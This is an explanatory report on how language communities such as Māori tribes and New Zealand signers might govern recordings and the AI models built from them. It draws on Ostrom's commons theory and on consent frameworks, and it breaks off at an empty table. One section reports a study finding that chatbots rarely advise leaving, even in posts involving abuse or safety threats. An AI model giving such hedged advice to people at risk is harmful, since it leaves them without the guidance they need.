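# Community governance of language data and the behaviour of AI models

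## What would it mean for a community to decide how a model behaves?

Under community governance of language data, the speakers of a language set rules for recordings and texts in that language, and for the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that developers build from them. One long-running example is Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that five Māori tribes jointly own. It has more than thirty years of recordings, many of them of fluent elders. Typing them out by hand was slow, so from 2018 its staff built software that turns spoken Māori into text, as the station recounts in *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022). They built it only from material that speakers contributed with full consent, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. Kukutai's *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (2024) explains that outside programmers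 must sign a contract that rules out surveillance, among other uses, before they can connect their products to the tools.

A broadcaster that trains a transcription tool on its own archive can decide a great deal about how that tool behaves, but very little about how a general-purpose chatbot behaves when a company on another continent trained it on text from many sources and Māori is only one of the languages it answers in. The difference comes from how developers make models and who can act at each step.

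### How a model gets its behaviour

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. Speech recognition models do something similar with sound as the input. Making a model takes roughly four steps.

Control over a model's behaviour starts with data, which here means any recordings, transcripts, books, web pages or conversations that a developer feeds into the model. Whoever holds the material can refuse to hand it over, and whoever assembles the collection decides what goes in. A community with a private archive has real power at this point, but it has much less over text that its members have already put on public websites, because a developer can copy that without asking.

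The program then trains by predicting the next word in a passage, comparing its prediction with the word that actually came next, and adjusting itself slightly. The usual penalty for a prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct word. The penalty is about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5, so lowering it means giving more probability to the words people wrote. Training adjusts numbers called the model's weights. Large models have billions of weights, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model.

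Training lowers the average penalty over the whole collection. If one word in a hundred thousand comes from a small language community, that community's way of speaking counts for one part in a hundred thousand of the average, unless the developer deliberately gives it more weight. Whoever pays for the computers makes that decision. According to Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, only a handful of firms and states can obtain the clusters of chips needed for the largest models. A speech recogniser for one language needs far less computing power, which is why a regional broadcaster can build one.

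Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. It turns a model that predicts text into an assistant with a recognisable way of behaving, such as refusing some requests and hedging on others. The original developer usually does this, but anyone who has the model's weights can do it again. If the weights are public, a community could fine-tune its own version to behave as it wants, without changing the original or anyone else's copy.

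The last step is release. A developer may keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), a way for one program to use another. The developer can then monitor requests, add standing instructions and cut off customers who misuse the model. If it publishes the weights instead, it has none of these controls over the copies. Garrido-Merchán treats such choices as tools of governance on a par with written rules, following the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's argument that technical architecture regulates people much as law does.

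Written rules usually take the form of a licence, a permission with conditions attached. An open licence, which is common in software, is a standard permission for everyone to use, copy and adapt a work on the same terms. Te Hiku Media declined to use one for its Māori data, arguing that most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from open material, so equal permission mainly helps those who already have them. It describes itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. The general term for this role is steward, meaning a person or body that holds data on a community's behalf and decides on access under the community's rules.

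### Access, use and conduct

"Control over AI" can mean control over who gets the data (access), what people do with the finished model (use), or what the model itself says and does (conduct). Gaining one kind of control does not bring the others, though people often talk as if it did.

Te Hiku Media controls access to its Māori data and does not release it openly. Even if nobody ever obtained a recording without permission, a company could still gather Māori text from public sources and train a chatbot on it. Controlling access to the archive would give the five tribes no say over who uses that chatbot, or over how it pronounces a place name or retells an ancestor's story.

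Control over use leaves a different gap, because a community can decide what a model is used for without having any say in how it was made or whether its output is right. In October 2026 Catherine Greenwood, who chairs the board for New Zealand Sign Language, asked whether Deaf people had taken part in making AI tools that teach signing and whether the tools used the right signs. *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language* (Dalton-Reedy, 2026) reported that Greenwood saw a very high risk in health care and in the courts. Suppose the board could approve or veto every use of signing software, and it approved use in hospitals. That power would not correct a wrong sign for a dose of medicine or determine whose signing went into the training footage.

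Deciding how a model behaves does not give a community control over who uses it or who keeps the data. Suppose a large developer invited Māori speakers to correct its speech model until it handled every dialect. The model would then behave as the speakers wanted, but it would transcribe tapped telephone calls as accurately as it transcribed elders. If the developer sold it to a police force, the speakers' work would have improved surveillance. The developer would also still have the recordings.

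Conduct is the least familiar of the three, but there is evidence that it can be measured. *Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026) uses 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for relationship advice and votes push the most approved answers to the top. Four models answered the same posts: OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, Mistral's Ministral 8B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and DeepSeek v3.2. They used words like "gaslighting" and "red flags" about as often as the human commenters did, but they rarely told anyone to leave. Language that urged or permitted action was five times as common as language that only validated feelings in the human answers, but only about a quarter as common in the models' answers.

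Van Nuenen then isolated 153 posts on which at least 70% of the qualifying comments leaned towards leaving. The gap between the models and the forum was widest on these posts. If uncertainty had been holding the models back, the gap should have narrowed where commenters largely agreed. On the posts in this group that involved abuse or threats to safety, the models recommended leaving at roughly half the human rate.

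The study has limits. Van Nuenen chose models that are cheap to run over the most capable ones, and the measurements rely on word lists. The models received only the text of each post and were not asked to answer as the forum would, so the results describe default behaviour, and a model with instructions might do better. Still, the defaults departed from the forum's norms even though those norms were public, written down in hundreds of thousands of comments and ranked by vote.

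### Who sets the norms now

Those defaults come mostly from the companies that train the models, and two of the largest now publish their intentions. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, whose current edition dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents this edition as a reorganisation around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Businesses that build products on the models direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. OpenAI calls this ordering the chain of command. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with the old and found the ordering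 essentially unchanged, with the Spec itself as the only source of instructions at the top level.

Anthropic gives *Claude’s Constitution*, an 84-page text from January 2026, final authority over its vision for Claude and a crucial role in training. The constitution covers the general-access Claude models, but some specialised models do not fully fit it. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

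Neither company gets exactly the behaviour it describes. Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short of the constitution, and OpenAI acknowledged in an earlier edition of its *Model Spec* (2025) that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document. A community that persuaded a developer to adopt its norms would face the same gap between the written norms and the model's behaviour.

Law and users also have some influence. The 2025 Spec listed protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals, and Mowshowitz reports that the new edition puts more weight at the top level on not breaking applicable laws or exposing private information. A community whose rules have legal force could influence a model's behaviour this way. Customs without legal force have to enter at a lower level. A Māori organisation that built a product on OpenAI's models could write its customs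 into the product's instructions, and the October revision added a default of following relevant social norms. But OpenAI set the limits on those instructions, and its training largely determines which norms a model treats as relevant.

Anthropic credits many people inside and outside the company with contributions to the constitution. It has released the text under CC0, a legal tool for giving up as many rights in a work as possible. Any community may therefore copy the constitution, rewrite it and train its own model on the result, but the community has no right to amend the text that Anthropic uses for Claude.

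### The case for community control, and the doubts

Much of the case for letting a signing community decide is that people who sign every day can tell a right sign from a wrong one, which a company's reviewers mostly cannot. Signers are also the people harmed when a model makes a mistake in a clinic or a courtroom.

Even developers with no interest in Indigenous rights also have a practical reason to accept community governance. Te Hiku Media attributes part of its success in gathering speech data to the trust it had built with Māori communities, after a long history of outsiders taking Indigenous knowledge without consent or payment. If that is right, some of the best data exists only because a trusted body governs it, and a developer who insisted on unrestricted access would end up with less data.

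Kukutai's argument concerns groups. Privacy law mostly protects individuals, but a technology company can draw inferences about a whole people from the data of some of its members. A woman who refuses to be recorded gains little if her cousins' recordings are enough to profile the family. Data sovereignty, the claim that a people has authority over data from and about it, wherever that data is stored, responds to this problem. The Māori technologist Amber Craig adds an economic complaint, warning that communities lose value when they keep giving their data to companies that "don't care about us" (quoted in Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*).

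Garrido-Merchán makes the case in terms of institutions. Debate about AI tends to consider two governors, the firm that owns the model and the state that regulates it. The people who produce and depend on a resource can also govern it themselves. Unlike the other two, this arrangement lets most of the people affected by the rules take part in changing them. Some Māori technologists are already trying it. Tukaki (2026), in *Māori-Led AI*, reported on a partnership that aims to put *tikanga*, Māori customs and protocols, at the centre of AI development.

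It can be unclear who "the community" is. Te Hiku Media, a tribal broadcaster, took its digital direction from resolutions that elders and other native speakers passed at a meeting in 2013. It answers to five tribes, but New Zealand law recognises the language as a treasure of the Māori people as a whole, who make up about 17% of the country's population. Even within the five tribes, 84% of members live outside the Far North. Some of them may want what the station wants, while others might prefer the best Māori chatbot from any supplier, on any terms, because their children are growing up in a city without elders to talk to. OpenAI and Anthropic have no mandate from Māori speakers at all, which is a strong reason to favour a tribal broadcaster over a foreign company, but it does not help to settle a disagreement between two groups of Māori.

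Enforcement looks weaker still. New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law, and Kukutai notes that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy rights. Indigenous communities elsewhere attach digital labels to cultural material in public collections, saying how others should treat it. The Passamaquoddy, a people of northeastern North America, have labelled wax-cylinder recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. The labels guide people who want to respect the community's wishes, but no court will enforce them. A signed contract is stronger, though it generally binds only those who signed. Besides legal documents, Te Hiku Media has a service that its customers need and that it could in principle switch off. A community that has already lost its data to a public web crawl has nothing comparable to withhold.

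It is also unclear whether a community's norms should bind anyone else. Van Nuenen treats the relationship forum as a baseline for measuring difference, not as a standard of good advice. Its voting system rewards moral certainty, and members who readily say "leave" assume that the person asking has money and somewhere to go. Few people would want every chatbot to adopt the forum's norms, however sincerely its members hold them. A small language community can also be wrong, or can have powerful members whose norms suit themselves. How much this matters depends on who has to live under the rules. A programmer who dislikes Te Hiku Media's terms can decline to sign and build something else. If the same tribes could dictate what a general-purpose model tells a billion users about Māori history, they would bind people who never agreed to it, including Māori historians who disagree with one another.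 That would need a much better justification than ownership of an archive.

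## What does the theory of shared resources say, and does language data fit it?

Irrigation farmers, herders and fishing villages have managed shared resources under their own rules for centuries. People who want communities to govern data often draw on research into how these groups did it. Drawing on this research makes sense only if recordings of a language are hard to share for some of the same reasons that a pasture is.

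### Hardin's pasture

In 1832 William Forster Lloyd, a political economist at Oxford, asked why cattle on England's common land were stunted and the grass worn bare. According to Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons*, he answered that a herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain, while everyone who grazes animals there shares the loss from overcrowding. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the argument famous in a 1968 essay, also called "The Tragedy of the Commons".

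Suppose ten herders share a pasture that is already full. One more cow is worth 100 to its owner, but it eats grass that the other animals need, so the herders lose 300 in total, or 30 each. The owner makes a net gain of 70, while the group as a whole makes a net loss of 200. Each herder gains 70 by adding a cow whatever the others do, so all ten add one. Each then gains 100 from their own cow but loses 30 for each of the ten cows added, and ends up 200 worse off.

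In general, an extra animal brings its owner a gain of *g* and causes a loss of *L*, shared equally among *n* herders. The owner benefits from adding it whenever *g* is more than *L*/*n*, and the group is worse off whenever *g* is less than *L*. Between those two values, the owner gains but the group loses, and this range widens as the number of herders grows.

Hardin concluded that freedom in a commons ruins everyone. The only remedies seemed to be dividing the pasture into private plots or having the state limit the herds. Garrido-Merchán traces the present habit of choosing between firms and regulators to govern AI back to these two remedies.

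### Ostrom's reply

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, replied that Hardin had described a pasture with no rules and wrongly assumed that every shared pasture was like it. *Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom, 2000) lists the standard model's assumptions: anyone can enter, the users are all alike and fully informed, they never talk to one another, and they take the rules as given. Economists call such a resource open access. Ostrom accepted that the model predicts well where those assumptions hold. But the model does not apply to a governed commons, such as a pasture where the village decides who may graze animals and how many each household may bring. Hardin conceded the point in 1998 and narrowed his claim to the "unmanaged commons", according to *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (Zhou and Ianchenko,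 2026).

Ostrom's theory concerns common-pool resources. A resource is common-pool if it is difficult to exclude people from it and one person's use leaves less for others. Economists call the second property subtractability. For example, once one boat lands a fish, no other boat can catch it. The definition applies whether the resource belongs to a state, a firm, a community or nobody.

Some of her strongest evidence came from Nepal, where Wai Fung Lam compared 150 irrigation systems, some governed by farmers and others by a national agency. The agency had foreign aid and modern engineering, while the farmers dammed streams with mud, trees and stones. After Lam allowed for differences such as terrain and size, the farmers' systems were in better repair, shared water more evenly and grew more rice.

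How farmers ever get that far is a puzzle, because someone who skips every meeting still benefits from the rules that come out of them. Ostrom wrote the individual's decision as a comparison. Let *D* be the extra benefit a user expects from new rules over the old ones. The user has reason to support the change only if

*D* > *C*₁ + *C*₂ + *C*₃,

where *C*₁ is the time and effort of agreeing on the rules, *C*₂ the short-term cost of changing habits and *C*₃ the long-term cost of monitoring. New rules become feasible when the inequality holds for every member of some coalition that is large enough to adopt them. In one village that means a majority and in another it means nearly everyone, or a few leaders. A winning coalition can also pass rules that leave its neighbours worse off, so self-government is no guarantee of fairness.

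### Eight design principles

Ostrom first looked for specific rules that successful groups had in common, but gave up because the rules varied too much from place to place. Instead, she found eight more general features that long-lasting systems shared and failed ones lacked, which she published in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She called them design principles, though she did not mean that the farmers and fishers had them in mind. Most of the cases below come from *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010).

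1. Clear boundaries around the group of users and around the resource. Villages with inshore fisheries control fishing mainly by keeping outsiders off their grounds.
2. Rules that suit local conditions, and benefits in proportion to what each user puts in. In the Swiss village of Törbel, one of the cases in Ostrom's book, a household could send to the alpine pasture only as many cows as it could feed through the winter. Farmers in one Andean irrigation system maintain the canals in proportion to the land they irrigate.
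3. A say in changing the rules for most of the people they affect. Groups of water users in Japan's Nishikanbara district amend their own daily rules. Residents of Endabeg, in Tanzania, belonged to a village assembly too, but it was ineffective, and management of the grazing land failed.
4. Monitoring by the users themselves or by people who answer to them. Households around Jylachitti Forest in Nepal paid two guards and supervised their work. At another Nepali forest, Dhulikhel, local authorities paid the guards and villagers did not oversee them, and overcutting was becoming a problem by the end of the study.
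5. Graduated sanctions, meaning penalties that start mild and grow with the seriousness and repetition of a breach. Three communities in Maharashtra, India, had such penalties on paper. Only the one that applied them strictly managed its forest well.
6. Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes. At Chilika Lake in India, fishing communities and newcomers competed without a workable forum, and violence in 1999 included the shooting of four community members.
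7. Recognition of the users' right to make their own rules, at least to the extent that government does not challenge it. Nepal's farmers have long had the authority to form water associations and enforce their rules.
8. Nested institutions, in which local bodies keep their own rules inside larger bodies that handle what no local body can. Many traditional irrigation systems have a layer of organisation for each branching of the canals.

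Cox and colleagues examined whether these features are associated with success in cases Ostrom had not used. They drew 77 separate cases from 91 studies published after her book. For each case, they recorded whether it reported long-term success or clear failure, and whether each feature was present. They split three of the features in two because, for example, a group can have a clear membership list but a vague territory. Many cases lacked the necessary detail, so the totals in the table differ from row to row.

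| Feature | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users take part in changing rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors exist | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
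| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap conflict resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Government recognises right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nested institutions | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Every feature is associated with success. Of the 28 cases with accountable monitors, 27 succeeded, but having monitors, whether or not they are accountable, is a much weaker sign of success. The association is weakest for nested institutions, which 13 of the 20 failures also had, and it is the only one that is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

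These are associations, and in some of them cause and effect may be reversed. One study of 95 community-managed forests found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hire guards once a forest is already in trouble. The 31 studies that never mentioned the principles supported them slightly more on average than the 60 that did, which suggests that the support is not just a result of scholars testing a famous theory and finding what they expected. Most of the outright criticism came from theoretical papers. It was that the principles miss local relationships and that a powerful few can capture a committee that looks democratic. The Tanzanian assembly suggests that these criticisms have some merit.

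A bigger limitation for this report is that 86 of the 91 studies dealt with forests, fisheries, irrigation, pasture or some combination of resources, so the table contains very little evidence about language recordings.

### Talk and punishment in the laboratory

Field cases differ in many ways at once, so Ostrom also ran experiments. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner tested whether people can keep promises about a shared resource when no outside authority enforces them.

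In one experiment, eight people divided tokens between two markets in each round. One market paid a fixed return, while the other worked like a fishery, with a return per token that fell as the group put more in. Players learned the group's total but not each person's choices. Game theory predicts that self-interested players will put 8 tokens each into the shared market, 64 in all, although the group earns most with a total of 36.

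The gap arises for the same reason as in the pasture example. If the group puts in *X* tokens in total, the net yield of the shared market (what it pays beyond the fixed return) is proportional to *X*(72 − *X*), which peaks at *X* = 36. A player who puts in *x* tokens receives a share proportional to *x*(72 − *X*). If the other seven players don't change their amounts, that share is largest when *x* = 72 − *X*. If all eight players do this and put in the same amount, *X* = 8*x*, so *x* = 8 and *X* = 64. Net yield is then proportional to 64 × 8 = 512, compared with 36 × 36 = 1,296 at the peak, so the group gets about 40% of the possible net yield.

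Players who could not talk did worse than that, because they put in even more than 64. Results improved greatly when players could meet face to face between rounds, although their promises were not binding. When the group total showed that someone had broken the agreement, players scolded the cheater without knowing who it was. The improvement depended on how many tokens players held. Mestelman (2014), in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*, puts net yield with talk at nearly 100% of the optimum when players had few tokens and at about 60% when they had many, probably because one person with many tokens can do more damage by cheating.

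In another version, players could not talk but could pay a fee to fine someone else. Theory predicts that nobody will do this, but players fined each other so often that net yield fell, even though overuse declined and gross yield rose. Most fines hit people who had taken too much, but a few looked like revenge by players who had been fined. The groups that did best talked and then chose to adopt their own system of fines. Their yield, after subtracting the cost of the fines, was 90% of the optimum.

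A later experiment with a more complicated resource had similar results. Costly fines did not improve the harvest by themselves, while the benefit of talking lasted after the players could no longer communicate. If this carries over to data, a community that publishes stern penalties on a website has adopted the measure that worked least well on its own.

### When breaking a rule pays

Punishment deters only if people expect to be caught. Suppose a breach brings a gain *g*, the chance of detection is *p* and the penalty is *F*. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, the breach pays when

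*g* > *p* × *F*.

If a developer can make 100 by using recordings against the rules and the chance of detection is 0.2, a penalty of 400 costs the developer 80 on average, so breaking the rules is still profitable. The penalty has to exceed 500 to remove the profit. At a detection rate of 0.9, it would only have to exceed about 111. If detection is impossible, no penalty is large enough.

In an experiment in rural Colombia, villagers who depended on local resources played a game in which they chose how much time to spend harvesting in a forest. Players in five villages could talk to one another, while those in five others faced a rule limiting them to the level of harvesting that was best for the group. Players under the rule had a 1-in-16 chance of inspection each round and faced a penalty if they were over the limit. At those odds, a penalty must be more than 16 times the gain to deter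 anyone. These players harvested more than those who had only talked. It seems that a weakly enforced outside rule can also displace the restraint people would otherwise have shown, an effect the formula leaves out.

Ostrom's mild first penalties can work for two reasons, even though the formula implies that a small *F* should deter nobody. First, detection is often close to certain in a village. Farmers in one Peruvian system, for example, irrigate a block of neighbouring fields at a time before moving on, so others can easily see anyone who takes water out of turn. Second, monitoring and enforcement work better when insiders do them, according to *Popular information*, the Nobel Prize website's account of Ostrom's work.

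A farmer also needs water again next year. If persistent cheating leads to exclusion, and future access is worth *V*, a breach is profitable only when *g* > *p*(*F* + *V*). With a gain of 100, a detection rate of 0.2 and future access worth 450, any fine above 50 is enough to deter a breach. A company that has copied an archive and trained its model may never need the archive again. *V* is then close to zero, so deterrence depends almost entirely on the fine and the chance of detection.

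### What copying uses up

Unlike the resources discussed so far, recordings don't run out. A thousand developers can train on the same elder's story without using it up. Exclusion doesn't match the definition either. A password can easily keep people out of a private archive, while nobody can keep them out of text on the open web. By the strict definition, then, neither the archive nor the public text is a common-pool resource.

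Copying also makes it harder to let people use a resource without letting them take it away. Economists in Ostrom's tradition divide property into five rights: to enter, to take things away, to manage, to exclude others, and to sell or lease any of these. A forest can admit walkers without letting them fell trees, and a walker leaving with a log is easy to spot. But anyone who can listen to a digital recording can usually copy it. The five rights still help describe the role of a steward, who can manage a resource and exclude others from it without having any right to sell.

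Garrido-Merchán relays the standard case for treating knowledge as a commons, which Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom made in 2007. They accepted that copying knowledge does not use it up, but argued that the labour and equipment needed to keep it usable are limited. In a language archive, someone has to store the recordings, correct the transcripts, note who is speaking and in which dialect, and answer requests for access. Time a curator spends on one request is not available for another. If everyone takes from the archive and nobody contributes to its upkeep, it decays.

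Speakers' time is even scarcer. If a company books one of the few fluent elders for forty hours of reading sentences aloud, the tribe's own project cannot use those hours, and nobody can train a replacement in time.

Trust may be the closest match to Hardin's pasture. Suppose a developer gains 100 by using recordings for something the speakers never agreed to, and as a result people turn away the next ten projects that ask, each of which loses 30. The developer keeps its gain, and the total loss of 300 falls mostly on collectors who did nothing wrong. Te Hiku Media, which credited trust for part of its success in gathering speech, would be one of those harmed.

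The quality of the text available in a language can also decline. Suppose a language has 10,000 web pages written by its speakers, and one careless site adds 90,000 pages of bad machine translation. Nine in ten pages are now machine-translated, so a model that learns equally from all of them will learn mostly from bad translations. The original pages are still there, but each bad page makes them harder to find. Small languages are much more exposed to this than large ones, because the same 90,000 pages would be a negligible share of the English text online.

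People also describe a community's loss of authority over its language, and of bargaining power, as depletion. If companies use recordings without asking and face no consequences, asking starts to look optional. A developer might pay 1,000 for access to the only good archive of a language, but almost nothing once a copy is circulating. Both losses are real, but they are losses of power, like those of a company whose trade secret has leaked. The theory of overgrazing isn't needed to explain them and offers no particular remedy.

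### Is the theory being stretched?

Garrido-Merchán goes much further than Hess and Ostrom. His taxonomy of what he calls commons-governed AI has five layers: data, computing power, models, knowledge (including tests of models) and energy. He combines these layers with functions taken from the eight principles to show which layers a project holds in common and which functions it performs for each. For example, a group might share recordings under firm membership rules but have no way to settle disputes over the model built from them. He argues that every layer is subtractable in some respect that matters for governance, even where the information itself is not.

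That last step makes the category of common-pool resources too broad, because almost anything valuable needs someone's labour to maintain it. If scarce labour is enough to qualify, a private company's customer database is a common-pool resource, and the category no longer separates fisheries from anything else. A defender can answer that the claim is only about the labour, and that people who share the work of upkeep are tempted to leave it to others. That seems right, but it supports a narrower theory than the one people usually invoke for community control of AI. It gives a reason to make users contribute to an archive's upkeep but does not, on its own, justify forbidding a use that places no burden on the archive.

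Rules for shared resources can also address the wrong problem. Many of Europe's famous shared landscapes now get too little grazing, which harms their habitats, but villagers designed the institutions that govern them to prevent overgrazing. A language can also suffer from neglect. If the rules around an archive are so strict that nobody builds a keyboard, a dictionary or a speech recogniser from it, they protect the recordings without helping the language. This is a serious argument against restriction for its own sake, but it doesn't rule out treating speakers and outsiders differently, as some licences try to do.

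Bad machine translation is more like pollution than overgrazing, and a small literature deals with shared resources that people want less of. Zhou and Ianchenko call these negative commons. The group has to control what people add, rather than what they take as in an ordinary commons. They examined two cases, the international trade in electronic waste and the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used free operating system. For Linux, the unwanted stock is faulty or malicious code. Experienced contributors called maintainers check each proposed change, and Zhou and Ianchenko read 53 recent email threads in which maintainers had rejected one. The project's leaders also impose sanctions. In 2021 they banned everyone with a University of Minnesota email address after researchers there deliberately submitted bugs.

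Zhou and Ianchenko conclude that Ostrom's principles tend to appear where people manage a harmful resource well, and that clear boundaries and nested layers matter most. Their two cases, Linux and electronic waste, cannot establish much, but the contrast is useful. Someone must approve code before it enters Linux, so bad code does no harm until then. A curated collection of Māori recordings can have a similar approval step. The web as a whole has none, so its problem looks more like that of electronic waste, of which the world produced about 62 million tons in 2022 despite a 1989 treaty.

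### Who belongs to the group

A more awkward mismatch is that speakers make the rules for language data, but a company elsewhere does much of the taking. The company does not depend on the language for a living and does not have to face the other users regularly. In Törbel, the villagers who lived under the grazing rules owned the cows, so overuse hurt them, and they met the other users every week. The laboratory evidence also doesn't match the situation with language data, since it comes from groups of eight equals who could all gain from restraint.

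Several conditions that Ostrom thought would help a group organise are also weak among speakers. She expected people to organise more readily when they depended on the resource for much of their livelihood, but few speakers earn anything from recordings. She also thought it helped if reliable signs of the resource's condition were easy to get. A farmer can see that a canal is running low, but a drop in trust may go unnoticed until people stop answering the phone.

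The theory is still very useful where speakers deal with one another. They have to agree on who may record whom, who pays for upkeep, who benefits and who hears complaints, and irrigators face much the same questions. *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance* (Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues, 2021), a guide from Mozilla and the Ostrom Workshop at Indiana University, turns the eight principles into questions for people who run shared data. It bases boundaries on a stated purpose as well as a list of members. Monitoring covers the quality of the data as well as who uses it, and sanctions take account of intent and harm. The guide also calls for rules on money, contributors' time and behaviour in the group's own forums. Problems in any of these areas can wreck a project even if its data policy is sound. The guide draws on earlier guides and on conversations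 with practitioners. Nobody has yet compared a large number of data projects that lasted with a large number that collapsed, as Ostrom did for irrigation.

A community can set rules for its own members, but to keep an outside developer from using its language data, it needs an authority that can enforce those rules or something the developer wants. A fishing village likewise needs a coastguard or something to bargain with to keep out a foreign trawler. The verdicts below consider both a community's rules for its members and its dealings with outside developers.

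| Principle | Verdict for language data | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Fits in part | An archive can have a login and a list of members. Text on the open web has neither, and people disagree about who speaks for a language. |
| Rules that suit local conditions; benefits that match contributions | Fits | Speakers can write rules around their own customs and ask users for money, tools or help with upkeep. |
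| A say in changing the rules | Fits in part | Speakers can meet and vote. Developers, and people elsewhere who use the resulting models, usually have no part in it. |
| Monitoring by users or people who answer to them | Fails | A steward can log who downloads a recording, but training happens out of sight on someone else's computers. |
| Graduated sanctions | Fits in part | A steward can warn, suspend and then cut off a user who needs continued access. A user who already has a copy has little to lose. |
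| Cheap conflict resolution | Fits in part | Speakers can settle disputes among themselves at a meeting. They share no such forum with a company overseas. |
| Recognition of the right to organise | Fits | In New Zealand, tribes can own a broadcaster and sign contracts over data. The state allows this without giving collective data rights the force of law. |
| Nested institutions | Fits in part | Families, tribes and national bodies can each take decisions at their own level. No body above them can bind developers worldwide. |

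## Who can consent for a language community, and to what?

Archives usually ask the speaker for permission before sharing a recording. Asking the individual works tolerably well for a medical record or a portrait, but a recording of a small language contains much more than information about its speaker.

Suppose a grandmother records an hour of family history for a company building speech software. She names her brothers, explains who married whom and tells a story from her mother's side. The recording reveals facts about dozens of relatives who signed no consent form. It also helps the company reproduce a way of speaking they share with her, because a synthetic voice trained on her vowels and turns of phrase will sound a good deal like her cousins.

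Shedlock, a Māori technologist interviewed by The Spinoff, regards individual ownership of such material as a European idea. Many people jointly hold the knowledge of a *whānau* (extended family), *hapū* (sub-tribe) or *iwi* (tribe). Copyright often makes things worse because it usually belongs to whoever made the recording, as Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Mana Raraunga* points out. A visiting linguist may therefore have more legal say than the speaker's family. Some Lakota people in the United States have fought over recordings of their elders for much the same reason.

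Researchers from Ngāti Tiipa, a hapū in New Zealand's Waikato region, have been collecting records of ancestors born between 1750 and 1900. Some of these records revealed trauma, often through relationships between close kin, so a descendant who agreed to publish them would expose every other descendant too. *The Māori Data Privacy Framework* (Clark, Kukutai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this kind of material, which belongs to the hapū, from a living person's email address or health record, over which that person has authority.

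Collective consent is permission that a community gives through its own decision process. It adds to the speaker's consent rather than replacing it. Releasing the grandmother's recording of her tribe's genealogy should therefore require both her consent and the tribe's.

### Free, prior and informed consent

The best-known standard for collective permission comes from the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Several of its articles use the phrase "free, prior and informed consent". Article 19 calls on governments to consult Indigenous peoples through their own representative institutions to obtain this consent before adopting laws or measures that may affect them.

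The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples does not define "free, prior and informed consent", but UN bodies have given the phrase a fairly settled meaning. Consent is free if nobody obtained it by pressure or manipulation. A company that offered to fund a village school only if the elders opened their archive would probably fail this test. Consent is prior if the request came before the work began and left people enough time to discuss it in their own way. It is informed if they understood the purpose, the risks, how long the work would last and what could not be undone. People must also be free to say no.

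The Declaration does not mention datasets. Article 31 gives Indigenous peoples the right to control their oral traditions and literatures, but it does not repeat the consent phrase. Researchers later connected the Declaration to data, notably at a 2015 workshop in Australia that led to Te Mana Raraunga, New Zealand's Māori Data Sovereignty Network. The Declaration is not a treaty, and governments dispute whether a duty to seek consent amounts to a veto. New Zealand voted against it in 2007 and endorsed it in 2010. Its Human Rights Commission now takes a broad view of Indigenous rights over data. Dayle Takitimu, who works on Indigenous rights there, argued that Māori have the right to determine how others collect, use and govern data about their communities, according to 1News' *HRC calls for human rights-centred, Te Tiriti-based approach to AI* (2026).

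For AI, "prior" is the hardest condition to meet, because so much of the data already exists. Te Kāhui Raraunga, the working arm of a group of tribal leaders concerned with data, released a framework for Māori data in AI in October 2025. Its lead technician, Kirikowhai Mikaere, said at the time that people had provided data without really giving permission for anyone to build AI with it (RNZ, *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data*, 2025). Mikaere wanted people to start asking for free and prior consent, including for images of themselves.

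The framework's safeguards apply mostly to government agencies, which would monitor their systems for bias, make clear who is accountable, be open about the algorithms they use and keep the ability to change or abandon a system that proves prejudiced. Te Kāhui Raraunga also asked for an independent monitoring body, a public register of government algorithms and an overhaul of the Algorithm Charter, the public sector's existing commitments. These measures would give Māori more influence over how the state uses AI. But the register would not show which foreign company had copied a Māori website, and an agency can decline to adopt the framework.

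### CARE and OCAP

Two sets of principles turn the general right into duties for people who hold data. First Nations in Canada began developing OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession) in 1998, during work on a national health survey. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous data groups, published CARE (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019. The alliance meant CARE to complement FAIR, a set of principles for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, which don't cover who should benefit.

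| Principle | What it requires for an archive of recordings |
|---|---|
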